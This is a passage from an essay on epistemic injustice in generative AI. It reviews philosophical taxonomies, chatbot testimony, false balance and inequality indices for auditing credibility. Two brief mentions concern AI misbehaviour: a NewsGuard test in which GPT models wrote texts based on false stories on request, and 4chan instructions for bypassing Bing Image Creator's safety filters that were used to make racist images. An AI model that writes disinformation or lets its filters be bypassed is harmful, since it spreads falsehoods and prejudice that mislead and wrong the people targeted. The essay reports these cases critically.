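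Coady noticed that his two kinds of injustice can conflict. If a group has unfairly been kept ignorant of a subject, its members are likely to be wrong about it, and "it is surely just as well if they are not given much credibility". His preferred solution is to separate the claims people are unfairly ignorant about from the claims on which others unfairly disbelieve them. A patient who had little schooling may be wrong about what opioids do to the body but right about how much his back hurts. A chatbot that gives him less credibility on both is treating his ignorance of pharmacology as a reason to doubt what he says about his own pain.

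### Kay and colleagues' four forms

Kay and colleagues apply Fricker's two kinds of epistemic injustice to generative AI and divide each in two. In amplified testimonial injustice, a model reproduces prejudices from its training data, and people believe the model over those it discredits. Their evidence comes from NewsGuard, which asked GPT-3.5 in January 2023 to write texts based on 100 false stories. It complied for 80 of them, and GPT-4 complied for all 100 two months later. GPT-3.5's texts included a denial of the Uyghur camps in the voice of the Chinese Communist Party and a claim that the bereaved parents of the Parkland school shooting were actors. Because NewsGuard requested these texts, the results don't show that either model would have discredited camp survivors' accounts if somebody had simply asked about the camps.

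Manipulative testimonial injustice happens when people deliberately use AI to discredit others. The website 4chan circulated instructions for bypassing the safety filters on Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, and researchers at Bellingcat, an investigative group, used them to produce racist and antisemitic images. Kay and colleagues also include false claims that real evidence is AI-generated, such as a US congressional candidate's claim that the video of George Floyd's murder was a deepfake. The candidate didn't need a chatbot to make this claim, because voters already knew that deepfakes existed. Of the four types, manipulative injustice has the best-documented harms, and because prejudiced people cause them, they don't depend on whether a machine can be prejudiced.

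In the third form, hermeneutical ignorance, a model misrepresents people because it lacks the cultural understanding to portray them. The example is a set of images from the generator Midjourney in which Native Americans, Japanese warriors and others from past centuries grin at the camera like modern Americans. It comes from a blogger's comments on one slideshow. The images were meant to be a time traveller's selfies, which may have encouraged the smiles.

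In access injustice, a system gives people different information depending on who they are. The evidence for this kind of injustice is better because researchers changed only the language of the question. Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023) asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes. On average, it reported more deaths from Israeli strikes when asked in Arabic than in Hebrew, and fewer deaths from a Turkish strike on alleged Kurdish fighters when asked in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. Readers of different languages therefore received different information. Whether the model also discounted the victims' testimony depends on which numbers were right, which the comparison between languages can't establish.

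### Mollema's "generative hermeneutical erasure"

Mollema adds a further form, erasure, in which people gradually lose their own ways of making sense of their experience because AI systems keep explaining the world in other terms. It differs from Kay and colleagues' third form, which concerns a model's lack of understanding rather than its effect on the people who rely on it.

One of Mollema's two main examples is the refusal of the Chinese model DeepSeek to identify the dissident artist Ai Weiwei. This censorship of a person doesn't fit well with his explanation that AI spreads a Western view of the world as if it were universal.

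The other comes from the Akan people of West Africa, whose concepts include *okra*, "that which gives life to the body", and *ntoro*, a spiritual inheritance from the father. In July 2025 Mollema asked ChatGPT questions such as "What gives life to the body?" and "How does fatherhood shape children?" The answers did not use the Akan concepts. He accepts that ChatGPT could define them and that it shouldn't give Akan answers to everyone by default.

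Asking a chatbot a few questions can show that it defaults to non-Akan concepts, but not that Akan speakers are losing theirs. To find that out, researchers would have to follow Akan speakers for several years and compare which concepts frequent and infrequent chatbot users draw on in their explanations. Until then, the erasure of Akan concepts is a plausible but untested prediction. The effect of chatbots may also be hard to separate from that of schools, churches and television, which have spread the same ideas for much longer.

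### Neither hearer nor testifier

Many philosophers would say that chatbots can't take part in testimony. Freiman (2024) gives three reasons in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*. A chatbot doesn't intend to tell anyone anything. Nobody can hold it responsible for whether its statements are true, so people blame the programmer or the user instead. And people can rely on it but can't trust it in the full sense, because a machine that lets them down hasn't betrayed them. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker (not Miranda Fricker) calls recorded announcements at railway stations "fake testimony" for similar reasons, although she agrees that passengers can learn the train times from them.

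Freiman proposes a separate category, AI-testimony, for outputs that state something, are generated and delivered without another human's direct involvement, and seem to the listener like something a person would say. The category describes how people use chatbots without attributing intentions to the machines, but it doesn't settle who is at fault when an output misleads someone.

The same doubts apply to the chatbot as a hearer, since it can't believe a patient too little if it doesn't believe or disbelieve anyone. The best reply is that the injustice can be between people. Suppose a clinic uses a chatbot to summarise patients' messages, and the summaries leave out pain more often when the patient writes in dialect. The doctor never learns of the pain, and the patient doesn't get the hearing the clinic owed him. The clinic is responsible, as it would be if a receptionist threw away some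 of the letters. The abstract of *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* makes a similar demand of police forces, juries and complaints panels, on the grounds that citizens aren't free unless they get a fair hearing when they contest wrongful treatment.

The objection therefore defeats the claim that a chatbot wrongs a speaker in the way the jurors wronged Tom Robinson, but it doesn't excuse the people who decide to listen to testimony through a chatbot. It also gives them a reason to name the witnesses in an answer, because if a chatbot can't vouch for a statement, the reader needs to know who does.

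### When the disbelief is accurate

A group may receive less credibility because its members are less reliable on the subject. Hummel (2026) raises this objection for medicine in *Privilege Under Review*, arguing that writers on AI and health often assume prejudice without showing it. Clinicians may override a patient because they trust software too much, for instance, which is a mistake but not a prejudice. He also cites the view that people suffer epistemic injustice only if they have relevant knowledge. Airline passengers care about a safe flight, but the pilot does them no injustice by ignoring their advice on how to fly.

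Hummel tests for injustice by comparing a system's accuracy with that of the people it overrides. He applies this test to NarxCare, software that scores American patients' risk of misusing or overdosing on prescription drugs. A 2021 study compared one of its measures with an established questionnaire on substance use. Patients whom the measure wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. Hummel concludes that this is a case of epistemic injustice, because the software overrides people who know something it gets wrong. If a better tool predicted addiction more accurately than patients or doctors, he thinks ignoring their views on that question might not be unjust. Its accuracy about addiction would not justify overriding what patients say about how much pain they are in.

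A low opinion of someone's testimony can be accurate and still result from past injustice. De Bruin's example is Marge Sherwood in the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, who rightly suspects Tom Ripley of murdering her fiancé. The men around her keep dismissing this as female intuition, and she becomes agitated and less coherent, which seems to confirm their view. Similarly, if doctors never believe the patient's description of his pain, he may start to exaggerate it or stop giving details, which makes his reports less reliable. A model trained on his later medical records would be right to give his reports less weight, but only because his doctors had trusted him too little.

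Unequal credibility alone therefore does not prove injustice. Anyone who alleges injustice needs evidence about reliability, and so does a developer who defends a gap in credibility by saying that one group is less reliable. Where researchers have fixed reliability in advance, as in the urn experiment, differences in reliability cannot explain the gap. In ordinary life, the evidence may be biased. Hummel mentions fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain although standard tests find nothing. A doctor who accepts only test results as evidence will always find these patients unreliable.

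Hummel's second, more controversial claim is that even a genuine epistemic injustice might be acceptable, all things considered, if avoiding it would make care worse. That may be true in some emergencies, but someone still has to justify the injustice, and the patient is entitled to hear the justification.

### Necessary omissions and false balance

Every summary leaves most things out, so omission can't be unjust in itself. Lackey uses the example of a surgeon to make the same point about hearers. Whether an omission is unjust depends on how much the reader loses and whether the same people are always left out. A 200-word answer about the Xinjiang camps can't quote a hundred former detainees. Leaving out one account loses little if the other detainees said the same thing, but leaving out all of them loses the main evidence. Readers lose nothing when an answer about the Earth's shape leaves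 out a flat-earther.

A single answer can't show whether omissions follow a pattern. A developer could generate several hundred answers about the same events, note which witnesses each one includes, and check whether the omitted witnesses had evidence that nobody else could supply. If most answers leave out survivors but include official statements, the word limit can't explain the difference, because it applies to both.

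Including more views creates the opposite danger, false balance. If an answer gives equal space and confidence to the survivors and to the government's denial, a reader may think the evidence is evenly divided. This is an injustice to the survivors because it gives the denial a credibility excess at their expense. Asking users whether an answer seemed balanced is not a good safeguard, because their values can affect their judgment. De Bruin cites research in which American conservatives more often rejected climate science and liberals more often rejected findings on gun control when the results conflicted with their values.

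A chatbot can include a view without endorsing it or giving it half the answer. It can report that the Chinese government denies the abuses, because the fact that it denies them is important, and then explain what the evidence supports. It can treat a flat-earther's claims the same way if someone asks about conspiracy theories. A developer therefore has to judge reliability before applying the inclusion standard.

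Fear of false balance can also be harmful. In Flint in early 2015, a chatbot that gave minority claims little space would have treated the residents' complaints as a fringe view. It could have avoided this by considering how each side knew what it claimed, instead of each side's size and rank.

### Measuring epistemic unfairness

Quaresmini and colleagues propose a way to measure such patterns. They start with an ideal condition *I*\* and the actual condition *I*, and define the deficit as

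Δ = |*I*\* − *I*|

In testimonial injustice, the gap is between a speaker's reliability and her credibility. In testimonial smothering, it is between what she could safely share under fair conditions (*I*\*) and what she does share (*I*). The same formula covers twelve injustices, each with its own pair of quantities.

They then use indices of inequality, several of them from economics, to describe how evenly people share a good such as credibility or attention. If *N* people have amounts ν₁ to ν_N with mean ν̄, the Jain index is

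*J* = (Σν)² / (*N* Σν²)

It is 1 when everyone has the same amount and 1/*N* when one person has everything. The Hoover index,

*H* = Σ|ν − ν̄| / (2*N*ν̄),

is the share of the total that would have to change hands to make everyone equal.

Suppose two systems assign credibility to four speakers, each talking about his or her own subject.

| | Reliability | Credibility, system A | Credibility, system B |
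|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| First survivor | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second survivor | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Flat-earther | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Sum of credibility deficits | | 1.2 | 0 |
| Jain index | | 1 | 0.80 |
| Hoover index | | 0 | 0.21 |

System A gives the patient and the survivors much less credibility than they deserve, yet it scores as perfectly equal on both indices. System B gives everyone the credibility they deserve but scores as less equal. An auditor looking for injustice therefore has to examine the deficits, not just credibility. Applying the Jain index to the deficits is not enough either, because it measures how equally they are shared, not how large they are. System A's three wronged speakers each have a deficit of 0.4, so their index is again 1.

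Because the general formula uses an absolute value, it would record excess credibility as a deficit unless the auditor counts only shortfalls. For example, System A gives the flat-earther 0.4 more credibility than he deserves, which the formula would record as a deficit of 0.4. Quaresmini and colleagues leave the modelling of credibility excess to future work.

Another of their indices measures how far two groups are separated across different places:

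*D* = ½ Σ |*a*ₖ/*A* − *b*ₖ/*B*|

Here *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are the numbers from each group in place *k*, and *A* and *B* are the groups' totals. Suppose a set of answers contains 80 official statements, with 60 in opening paragraphs, and 40 survivors' accounts, with 10 in opening paragraphs. Then *D* = ½(|0.75 − 0.25| + |0.25 − 0.75|) = 0.5. Half of the survivors' accounts would have to move to the opening paragraphs to match the official statements, though the index doesn't measure whether they should.

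In a simulation, Quaresmini and colleagues showed why an auditor needs more than one index. They modelled a social network of 100 people in two equal groups, with most connections inside each group. In one version, the platform repeatedly increased the influence of one group. In another, it did the same for 50 people chosen at random. Both boosts made attention more unequal, and by most indices the random boost had the larger effect. An auditor who looked only at overall inequality would therefore have preferred the boost to one group, even though only that boost substantially increased the separation between the groups.

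They also applied the indices to people's final opinions. When the platform favoured one group, the opinion values of the highest fifth of people added up to 2.67 times those of the lowest fifth, compared with 2.33 times without any boost. This is harder to interpret as unfairness, because a person with an opinion of 0.8 has a different view from someone at 0.4, not twice as much of something valuable.

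Quaresmini and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas measure the size and pattern of a deficit but don't establish what makes it wrong. Prejudice, unequal schooling and a random software fault could all produce the same numbers. The results also depend on finding a good proxy for what is being measured. Counting how often answers mention survivors, for example, doesn't show whether readers believe the survivors.

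Some deficits would not show up in measurements. Suppose the patient is right about his pain 90% of the time and his doctors treat him as right 60% of the time, a deficit of 0.3. If their disbelief eventually makes his reports right only 60% of the time, the measured deficit falls to zero, although he is worse off than before. Smothering can also go unmeasured, because an auditor rarely knows what a survivor who stayed silent would have said.
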